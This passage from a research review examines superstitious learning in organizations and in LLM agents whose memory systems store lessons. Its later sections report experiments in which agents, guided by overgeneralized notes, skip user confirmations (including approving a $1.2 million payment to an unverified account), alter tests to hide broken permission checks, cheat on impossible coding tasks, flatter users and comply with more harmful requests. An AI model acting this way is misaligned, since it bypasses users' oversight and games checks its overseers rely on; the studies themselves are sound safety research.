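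Success can also teach managers a false lesson that leads them to change too much instead of too little. *Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* proposes that managers whose firms have survived years of competition overestimate how well their firms can change, and so are especially inclined to move into new areas. It also proposes that these moves are more likely to fail because the firms are closely adapted to their old areas. A test of firms or AI agents that measures only excessive persistence would miss this error.

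### Routines in a card game

Laboratory studies of routines have often used Target the Two, a card game that Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan devised. It has the advantage that researchers can work out the better strategy for every deal. Two players use the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs, and try to get the two of hearts onto a target. Each player holds one card, which the other cannot see. One card lies face up on the target, another lies face up beside it, and two are face down. The players take turns to swap the card in their hand for one on the table, or to pass. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the color stays the same, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if the number does.

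Take a deal from Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*. The three of clubs is on the target and the Colorkeeper holds the two of hearts, but cannot play it because the colors differ. There are two ways out:

- Number first: the Colorkeeper swaps the two of hearts for the two of clubs, which lies face up, and the Numberkeeper picks up the two of hearts. The Colorkeeper puts the two of clubs on the target, and the Numberkeeper replaces it with the two of hearts. This takes four moves.
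- Color first: the Numberkeeper finds the three of hearts among the face-down cards and puts it on the target. The Colorkeeper can then play the two of hearts. This takes five moves, including two passes.

Egidi had 32 pairs play the same 40 deals and paid them more for finishing faster. On this deal, five pairs found the four-move solution, six found the five-move solution, and three needed twelve moves or more. Egidi concluded that there are too many whole sequences for players to memorize, so they learn a few simple rules that connect a situation to an action, explore only some of the possible rules, and reconstruct the rest as they play.

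Other deals favor one strategy much more clearly. In 1997, Egidi and Narduzzo had one group practice on deals that were easier to solve number first, and another on deals that were easier color first. Both groups then played the same series of deals. Each group kept using the strategy from its own practice more often, and some pairs used it on every deal, even where the other strategy was clearly shorter. Because the later deals were the same for both groups, neither their difficulty nor a general preference for one strategy can explain the difference between the groups.

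In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Cohen and Bacdayan argued that people store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, which holds skills and habits. This makes the routine fast and reliable, but people can also apply it automatically where it does not fit. An agent reads its stored procedure as text each time, so this explanation does not directly apply to agents, even if the behavior looks similar.

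A pair might also keep using a strategy because both players have to switch together. If only one does, their moves no longer fit together. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) removed this obstacle by having one person play both roles. They recruited 480 people at an Italian music festival and gave them up to 32 deals in 25 minutes, with €50 for the best player in each group of 20. One strategy was best throughout the first 16 deals, and either could be best in the rest.

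Attanasi and colleagues called players routinized if they used the practiced strategy on at least 75% of the later deals they completed. Among players who reached those deals, 19% of those trained number first and 35% of those trained color first were routinized. So solo players can also get stuck in a practiced strategy, though most did not. The study had no untrained group, so some of these players may have preferred their strategy even without the training.

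Among players who had not mastered the practiced strategy, those who stuck to it did better overall, because the others lost time looking for alternatives. Among players who had mastered it, the flexible ones needed fewer moves but took longer, and the two groups performed about equally overall. An agent faces a similar trade-off if each step of reasoning uses compute, so a researcher who counts only extra actions could conclude that reusing a familiar procedure is a mistake when it saves enough reasoning to be worthwhile.

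Researchers can use these experiments to separate the effect of past practice from luck and office politics, which they cannot do with company histories. But a wasted move in a card game has almost no consequences, and nobody's career depends on the old strategy. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how long a firm would keep an old strategy once its losses became large.

### Learning curves

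Practice usually improves performance. Levitt and March quote a curve for airframes in which labor cost per airframe falls by about 19% each time total output doubles (an exponent of 0.3). Factories that follow such a curve repeat their work many times and can easily count the result.

The evidence on acquisitions is mixed. Zollo's review includes one study in which frequent buyers did worse, two in which experience helped, and one, by Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in which performance first fell with experience and then rose. They interpreted this pattern to mean that buyers first apply old lessons to deals that only look similar, and later learn to tell the deals apart. An agent that retrieves lessons by similarity could go through the same early stage. In Zollo's own data, the number of earlier acquisitions had no significant direct effect on performance, while codification and variety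 were both associated with better results.

A process can improve while it still contains useless steps, so a falling cost curve does not rule out superstition, just as a rising score does not rule out a competency trap. Zollo describes how Intel copies its successful chip factories down to the color of the walls and the size of the screws. Its managers copy the wall color because they are unsure what matters, and they do not claim that the color does. They would be superstitious only if they credited the color with the factories' success.

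## Experiments on single stored lessons

A researcher can give fresh sessions of one AI model the same task and change only what is in memory, which isn't possible with a company. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 used this approach to test whether models write lessons that the evidence doesn't support, and whether agents act on them.

### A lesson from bad luck

The most direct test of superstitious learning is *Lessons from Luck*, in which the experimenter decides whether a run succeeds. Nakayashiki published the protocol and analysis code before collecting the main results, 90,084 answers from 11 models.

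The experiment used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. A log recorded each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one sample setting, the better tool had 202 successes in 240 runs and the worse one had 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would not justify switching tools.

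The scripted agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and got either a success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run using ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session then received the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The table shows how often these sessions named the worse tool, averaged over the models.

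| Memory item | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that run | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Lesson from a run with the opposite outcome | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Nakayashiki's main measure is a difference-in-differences. In sessions with the matching lesson, the rate of wrong choices was 11.5 points higher after a failure than after a success. In sessions with the irrelevant fact, it was only 0.3 points higher, so a failure had little effect by itself. The difference between these two figures is 11.2 points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. This measure excludes any effect that a lesson would have regardless of the previous result.

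Every session had the full log, and the lesson contained no observations that weren't already in it. A perfectly careful reader who knew where the lesson came from would have ignored it. If the tools differ as much as they do in the sample setting, the 11 extra wrong choices per hundred runs would mean two or three fewer successes.

The lesson from the failure had almost no effect on sessions whose previous run had succeeded. The wrong choices therefore depended on the lesson and the reported failure together. They may have come from the lesson's advice or from reading about the same failure twice. A memory item that recorded the failure without advice could distinguish between these explanations, but Nakayashiki did not include one.

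### Where the wrong choices came from

Six of the eleven models in this average showed a clear effect: Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Their estimates ranged from +0.105 for Grok to +0.352 for Qwen. For the other five, the data ruled out an effect as large as 0.10. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no wrong choices in the cases that this measure compares, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had small positive estimates of +0.047 and +0.031. Each model read only lessons it had written, so a low score could mean that it wrote sound lessons or that it ignored unsound ones.

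Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was +0.042 with the statement and +0.181 without it. The smaller figure is the better estimate of outright error, since without the statement it is debatable whether switching tools is a mistake.

Two of the published lessons, both from settings with the statement, suggest different ways for luck to affect the next choice. After the better tool failed by chance, Grok 4.7 wrote that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." The session that read this lesson switched tools. The lesson closely fits the definition of superstitious learning because it is a false general belief drawn from one uninformative event. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool if the first one fails and the run allows another action. This is sensible advice for recovering within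 a run, but the next session misapplied it by choosing the worse tool at the start of a new run, even though the log showed 309 successes in 365 runs for the better tool and 196 for the worse one. Nakayashiki did not measure how common each kind of lesson was.

A quick inspection of the lessons would not have identified the models at risk of choosing the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons from failures, yet never chose it in its sessions. In one of these lessons, it described a single failure as "expected variance". Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons, but chose it in 10.5% of runs after a failure.

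Nakayashiki added a note to some sessions with an instruction to use the worse tool first. The note gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers, although both followed misleading lessons that they had written themselves. A test that only planted an obviously bad instruction would have missed some of these failures.

### Two changes to the writing instructions

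Nakayashiki also tested two ways to improve the lessons. The first added a note to ReasoningBank's instructions asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The second used one set of instructions for both successes and failures, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. Averaged over all 11 models, the rate of wrong choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5% with the added note and to 3.1% with the single set of instructions. The table gives the rates for the six models that showed a clear effect.

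| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Common instructions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

The common instructions worked for five of the six models, and the added note worked for three. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The common instructions both treated all outcomes alike and included the option of changing nothing, and either change might explain their success.

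All the failures in the experiment were meaningless, which favors any instruction that makes a writer less likely to recommend a change. A developer would also need to know whether the new instructions stop a model from noticing that a tool has really broken. In each session, a model read one lesson once and chose between two tools without running either. The results therefore do not show how often working agents meet such situations, whether an agent would return to the better tool later, or whether errors would build up as it rewrote its memory.

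### Bad luck and good luck

In another part of the experiment, the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to succeed. The resulting lesson almost never led agents to choose that tool again in later sessions, as it should have if they credited success to whatever they had just done. Agents chose the worse tool in 0.4% of sessions with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact, and the difference-in-differences was +0.002. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a hint of an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 settings with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

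Some agents avoided a good option after a bad experience, but a good experience did little to make them choose a bad option. This pattern resembles the hot stove effect more than it resembles Levitt and March's organizations, which in good times credit the routines they happen to be following. But the cause must be different. In the hot stove models, the asymmetry develops only later, because the unlucky learner stops collecting evidence. Here it appeared in the next choice, in sessions that already had hundreds of results for both tools.

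The writing instructions are one possible cause. ReasoningBank's instructions for failures have the model consider why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which assumes that something was wrong with the agent's approach. A lesson based on that assumption has to recommend a change, and with two tools the obvious change is to use the other one. The improvement under the common instructions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

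The design of the comparison may also have made false lessons more likely after bad luck than after good luck. The scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, so a writer had less of an argument to turn into a lesson after a lucky success. A failure by a tool that works 85% of the time is also more surprising than a success by one that works 60% of the time.

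Superstition after success could still appear in a different experiment. Levitt and March's examples mostly concern routines whose effect nobody has measured, but these agents had a precise record of the alternative. A fairer test would put a useless step into a successful run, give later sessions no log of runs without that step, and count how many of them repeat it.

### Misleading associations in memory

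Agents can also act on a false connection that nobody has stated as a lesson. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies spurious correlations, in which two things go together although neither causes the other. It distinguishes three sources:

- **A recorded common cause.** In the simulated household ALFWorld, a task that involves heating food brings up memories that mention the microwave. It also makes going to the microwave the right action. An agent may learn to go there whenever a retrieved memory mentions it.
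- **An unrecorded common cause.** A user's unstated preference may affect both what the agent stores and which action is right.
- **Selective storage.** Suppose a run succeeds if the tool is good or the task is easy, and the agent stores only successes. Every stored run with a bad tool will then involve an easy task, so the two seem connected.

The researchers searched trajectories for pairs of variables that were statistically associated but had no causal path between them. They used household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and questions about long conversations, and built test queries that would trigger the false associations. They tested three models without a memory and with each of four memory systems. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. The last three columns show how often the model relied on each kind of false association, so lower numbers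 are better.

| Memory system | Success on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

All four systems improved ordinary performance but also made the model rely much more on false associations, and AriGraph had the largest effect on both. The systems find memories by association with the current task, so a system that is good at finding relevant entries is also good at finding misleading ones. An agent can therefore beat its no-memory baseline by a wide margin while acting on many false connections.

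The increase is partly built into the comparison, because an agent without a memory has no misleading entries to follow. The researchers also chose queries that would cause trouble. The percentages therefore measure how susceptible an agent is when a false association is present, not how often agents are misled in normal use. The behavior resembles superstitious learning in that the agent acts on a connection that isn't causal, but the benchmark does not test whether the agent would have formed that connection itself from an unlucky coincidence.

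*The Trap of Trajectory* also introduces a correction called CAMEL. Many memory systems represent each entry as a list of numbers and retrieve the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the current task. CAMEL subtracts from each new entry's numbers the average for entries written in the same situation, which leaves mostly what is particular to that entry. At retrieval, it ranks entries lower if their apparent relevance depends on features that vary mainly between situations. With Llama 4 and G-Memory on household tasks, CAMEL reduced reliance on unrecorded common causes from 57.6% to 38.3%, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. It makes misleading entries less prominent but does not check whether any entry is true.

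### Harmless requests that become general rules

Qwen's lesson about the backup tool was sound advice that a later session applied too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this kind in five Claude models and GPT-5.6. They distinguished two ways a memory can cause harm outside the situation it came from. The agent can make an error in writing, where its note covers more situations than the original interaction justified, or a later session can make an error in reading, where it applies a memory beyond its stated scope. If an agent with only a transcript of the original interaction goes wrong in this way, the error must be in reading, because the transcript adds nothing to what happened.

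In one experiment, a user asked the agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Fresh sessions then received the note, the transcript or no memory. They worked on simulated tasks with a hidden problem that made it important to consult the user or run a check.

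In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed." A later task was to apply a configuration that would send about $1.2 million in vendor payments to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten attempts without the note, but applied the configuration every time with it.

In a second experiment, an agent spent ten sessions working on a program that was correct but failed an outdated test, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent kept a note about this work. Liang and colleagues then gave it 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. They counted how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect. The table shows the Claude models' results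 in both experiments. The results for the first experiment are from everyday tasks, such as those involving appointments and benefits.

| Model | Skipped a needed check: no memory | With transcript | With note | Hid a defect: no memory | With transcript | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
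| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The transcript column for skipped checks shows clear errors in reading. Opus 4.8 did as badly with the transcript as with its own note, so writing the note does not appear to have made matters worse. For hidden defects, most of the harm occurred when models read notes. Sonnet 5 almost never hid a defect after reading the transcripts of ten repairs, but usually did after reading its own summary of them. The gap between transcript and note is only a rough measure of writing errors, because a short note is also easier to notice and apply than a long transcript. Fable 5 hid defects at low rates partly because a safety filter stopped many of its sessions.

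Liang and colleagues also had a model rate 599 of the notes about confirmation on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Agents skipped needed checks nearly as often with notes at the lower levels (79% of the time) as with notes at the highest level (86%). GPT-5.6 phrased only 15% of these notes as standing rules, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still made it skip more checks. A developer who reads the notes and removes only the sweeping ones would therefore fail to prevent many of the skipped checks.

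The same thing happened with requests about feedback. With a memory of a distressed user asking for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems in 55% of cases when the user had supposedly written it, up from 21% without a memory. With a memory of a user complaining that lenient feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7 judged 40 sound arguments and reported flaws 60% of the time, up from about 1%.

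More capable models were not reliably safer. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the harmless test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the older Sonnet 4.6's rate by only four percentage points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, rose from 18% to 19%.

Liang and colleagues designed every later task to fall outside the memory's proper scope, and the software always supplied the memory. They also asked the agents to keep notes that would help the user in future sessions, which encourages them to write general rules. These choices make the failures easy to detect, but they also make the failure rates a poor guide to ordinary use.

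The notes about confirmation record what a user wants, not what causes success, so they are not superstitious learning. The notes about tests come closer. Updating the test was right because the program's developers had deliberately changed its behavior, but an agent that remembers only that the update solved the problem has lost the reason it worked. These successes misled later sessions, unlike the lucky successes in Nakayashiki's experiment. They were not due to chance, and the agent had no log showing that the old action was now wrong.

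### Copying past runs

A false lesson does harm only if the agent acts on it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents closely follow the answers they have stored. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent stored past tasks with its answers and retrieved the most similar ones as examples. The more the current task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer.

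Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so that correlation alone doesn't prove copying. A better test replaced the agent's stored answers in the driving task with correct ones while keeping the same retrieved tasks. Performance improved at once for agents that had been adding their own runs, so errors in the stored answers had been affecting new answers. For agents that added every run, or every run that a model approved, the gap between performance with the stored answers and with the correct ones grew as they worked, which is a clear case of error reproduction.

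Xiong and colleagues then varied which runs the agent could add. Under the strictest rule, it could add a run only if the answer was correct or, for driving, close enough to the true path.

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
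| Those that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though only very slightly for network attacks. Storing only what a model approved helped greatly with health records, but the driving agent did worse than it had with just its starting set. The strict check gave the best results throughout, but it requires the correct answer, which an agent in real use usually doesn't have. Xiong and colleagues used this check as a substitute for a human reviewer.

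They also tested rules for deleting runs. One rule removed runs that the agent had rarely retrieved recently. This cut the memory by more than half and rarely changed performance by more than two points. Another rule removed a run if the agent had used it several times and the average result was poor. Requiring several uses prevents the rule from deleting a good example after one unlucky result. When the strict check judged the results, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deletion can therefore improve or damage an agent's memory, depending on whether the agent can tell good results from bad ones.

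### When the content of a lesson makes no difference

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. If an agent uses a memory, altering that memory should change what the agent does, so they tampered with the memories of four systems, including ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, and measured how much performance changed. They shuffled the steps of stored trajectories or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the stored lessons or replaced them with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols.

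Corrupting the stored trajectories usually hurt performance a lot, while corrupting the lessons had little effect. For example, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of household tasks with G-Memory intact. Replacing the example trajectories with irrelevant ones reduced this to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols reduced it only to 77.6%. Results were similar for larger and smaller models, although on some knowledge questions neither kind of memory made much difference, probably because the models could answer without it.

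ReasoningBank gives the agent only lessons, so trajectories could not have overshadowed them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols made little difference and sometimes raised success. The agent seemed to benefit more from having a block of advice in its input than from the content of that advice.

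These findings agree with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose agents stored past runs rather than lessons. They fit less well with the experiments by Nakayashiki and by Liang and colleagues, in which agents clearly acted on short written advice. Two differences between the studies help explain the discrepancy.

One difference between the studies is what the researchers measured. Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared overall success rates, which stay the same if a lesson helps with some tasks and hurts equally with others. Their examples include lessons that hurt. In one, a user asked how much money to expect back for a canceled order. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent reported $2,126.32 from the wrong order. Without lessons, the agent opened the details and gave the correct amount, $365.42. Nakayashiki instead recorded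 a single choice that the lesson could plausibly change, which is a much more sensitive test.

The lessons also differed in what they recommended. One of the ExpeL lessons advised looking up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. A capable model would probably do that anyway, so replacing the lesson with symbols doesn't reduce performance. A note that tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation, however, changes what the agent does.

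An experiment by much of the same team supports this explanation. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect lessons from harmless tasks with ReasoningBank, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web requests without lessons and 51% with them. When the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount, the figure was 38%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The lessons described how to get tasks done, which may have made the agent more inclined to act than to refuse. On an ordinary task the agent would act anyway, so this would hardly affect its success rate.

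The studies also differ on which form of memory has the larger effect. Trajectories mattered more than lessons in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas notes usually had a larger effect than transcripts in Liang and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the old and new tasks were more alike in the first study. An agent can copy steps from the trajectory of a similar household task. A transcript about deleting a file contains no steps for a payment run, but a note to proceed without asking seems to apply to both.

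## Experiments in which agents keep rewriting their memory

Most experiments on single lessons end once an agent has read a memory and acted on it, but a working agent keeps updating its memory. Several studies from 2026 followed agents through tens or hundreds of updates. Some agents kept their gains, while others improved at first and then did worse than they would have without a memory.

### Gains from stored experience

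Memory has often helped agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, map, forum and software-development sites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to its developers. Agent Workflow Memory's developers reported a rise from 32.7% to 36.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Later tests by critics of such designs also found gains. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran Reflexion with three models on three sets of tasks. It averaged a 52.9% success rate, against 40.6% for a plain agent without memory, and did better in all nine combinations of model and task set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that Agentic Context Engineering raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on simulated household tasks from 54% to 79%.

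An agent that already performs well has less to gain from a memory. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the WebArena tests with a GPT-5 mini agent that solved 54.8% of the tasks without a memory. Over three runs, ReasoningBank raised that rate by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it by 0.7 points.

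### Improvement followed by decline

Zhang and colleagues gave models useful material to learn from, such as expert trajectories and correct solutions, so that bad source material could not explain flaws in the resulting memory. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, a model consolidated four new trajectories into memory at a time. The agent's score peaked at about the 20th update and then declined until the 100th, regardless of the memory's size limit. In some cases it fell below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with procedures that Agent Workflow Memory had extracted from 8 examples. With procedures from 128 examples, its success rate was 20%, the same as with no memory.

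The most striking result involves 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which a solver works out from examples how to transform a colored grid. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without a memory. A model then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions in view and updated a set of lessons after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When the model instead consolidated all the solutions in one pass, GPT-5.4 continued to solve every puzzle. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show that this is roughly the accuracy.)

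Regression to the mean probably exaggerates this fall, because the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point loss is still large and is a better estimate of the harm.

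Letting more capable models manage their own memory did not prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues put four models in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything it had stored, and tested them as they worked through a stream of puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
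| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory score, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell to or below that level. Comparing each model's peak score with its final score also exaggerates the decline, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. Comparing the final score with the no-memory score is more reliable, and by that measure two models finished ten points lower, one finished the same and Claude Sonnet 5 finished higher.

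Input length does not explain these results. When Zhang and colleagues padded the agent's input to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points.

### How sound experience becomes a bad lesson

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways consolidation goes wrong, one of which is that a model groups the wrong experiences together. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for which shapes to change. When a model had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged examples from different families into one lesson. It could tell the families apart, since a model that could keep the original examples held some from all six, but only after 71 steps.

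A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it holds. In the household tasks, advice about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. On a sequence of 15 science tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared a memory shared across all the tasks so far with a fresh memory for each task. The shared memory fell further and further behind, and overgeneralized entries built up in it about five times as fast, according to labels assigned by a model.

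A narrow stream of tasks causes the opposite problem. After a model repeatedly consolidated puzzles from a single family, the agent could still solve those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations.

A lesson that leaves out when it applies is false, even if every trajectory behind it was sound. This resembles superstitious learning, but it can happen without bad luck. One WebShop procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and the agent succeeded more often after Zhang and colleagues removed the procedure.

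The schedule of memory updates affects success even when the trajectories are the same. On household tasks, success was 17 to 38 points lower when a model built the memory batch by batch than when it wrote it in one pass. Success declined faster when batches mixed several kinds of task. During later updates, a model still sees its early mistakes and can build on them.

### Trajectories as a control

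If consolidation adds value, lessons should help agents more than the trajectories they were drawn from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving agents the trajectories as examples. The table shows success rates on household tasks and on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps.

| Tasks and model | No memory | Trajectories | Agentic Context Engineering | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
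|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| Household, GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Household, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 19% | 8% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |

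Trajectories did best in six of the seven rows, often by a wide margin. In the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, Agentic Context Engineering scored eight points higher. The trajectories were summaries of individual runs, so this control mainly tests the value of combining experience across runs and provides little evidence on whether summarizing a single run does harm.

On the stream of puzzles, a model that could choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating examples kept most of them and wrote few lessons. It did about twice as well as a model that had to consolidate at every step. Taking away the option to consolidate made no difference. But Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent cannot keep everything forever, because the record grows without limit.

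### Why agents that never rewrite can also decline

Song, Wu and colleagues (*Hippo*, 2026) seem to have found the opposite. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol work through a sequence drawn from 450 software-repair tasks, and tested them at intervals on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. Two of the memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, accumulated entries without consolidating them. Both helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse on both sets of tasks than it did without memory.

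Song and colleagues' own design, Hippo, has the agent attempt each task eight times. A model compares the attempts and writes a lesson that includes the conditions for using it. If the new lesson overlaps or conflicts with an old one, the software can delete the old entry and add a replacement, while all other entries keep their exact wording. After 400 tasks, Hippo held 83 entries and ReasoningBank held 665. Agents using Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. On each set, this was more than 20 percentage points above the better of the two other designs.

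Zhang and colleagues blame consolidation for the decline, while Song and colleagues blame the lack of it. Most of this conflict disappears when their tests of specific update rules are compared. Zhang and colleagues used puzzles, and Song and colleagues used WebArena.

| Update rule | Puzzles | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% with earlier lessons in view, 70.0% without | 70.1% |
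| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% | 72.9% |
| Keep trajectories instead | 76.6% | Not tested |

Rewriting existing lessons was the worst rule in both studies, and on WebArena it left the agent well below its no-memory baseline of 64.2%. Consolidation, as Song and colleagues use the term, is closer to replacing whole entries, which also did much better than rewriting in Zhang and colleagues' test. It is still unclear whether an agent should store lessons at all. Trajectories beat every kind of lesson on the puzzles, but Song and colleagues did not test trajectories.

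Letting a model see its earlier lessons while it writes new ones may do more harm than rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging part of an update. In their experiments, forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by only 6.8 points when the model could still see its earlier lessons. Hiding those lessons added another 20 points.

Hippo's eight attempts per task take a lot of compute, which a developer could instead use to retry tasks with an agent that has no memory. On four of the WebArena sites, Song and colleagues found that such an agent solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while Hippo's average success rate on a single attempt was 71.8%. Retrying can replace a memory only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, but Song and colleagues reasonably propose it as a standard comparison for memory designs.

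### Error reproduction

Hiding earlier lessons may help because it interrupts the spread of errors from one lesson to the next. Error reproduction, a term from Wang and colleagues, happens less directly, through the agent's trajectories. Suppose a lesson tells a household agent to search every cupboard before going to the microwave, and some of the runs that follow this advice succeed. A model that writes new lessons from those trajectories may repeat the advice because the successful runs include the cupboard search. Deleting the original lesson would then leave both the trajectories and the new lesson in memory.

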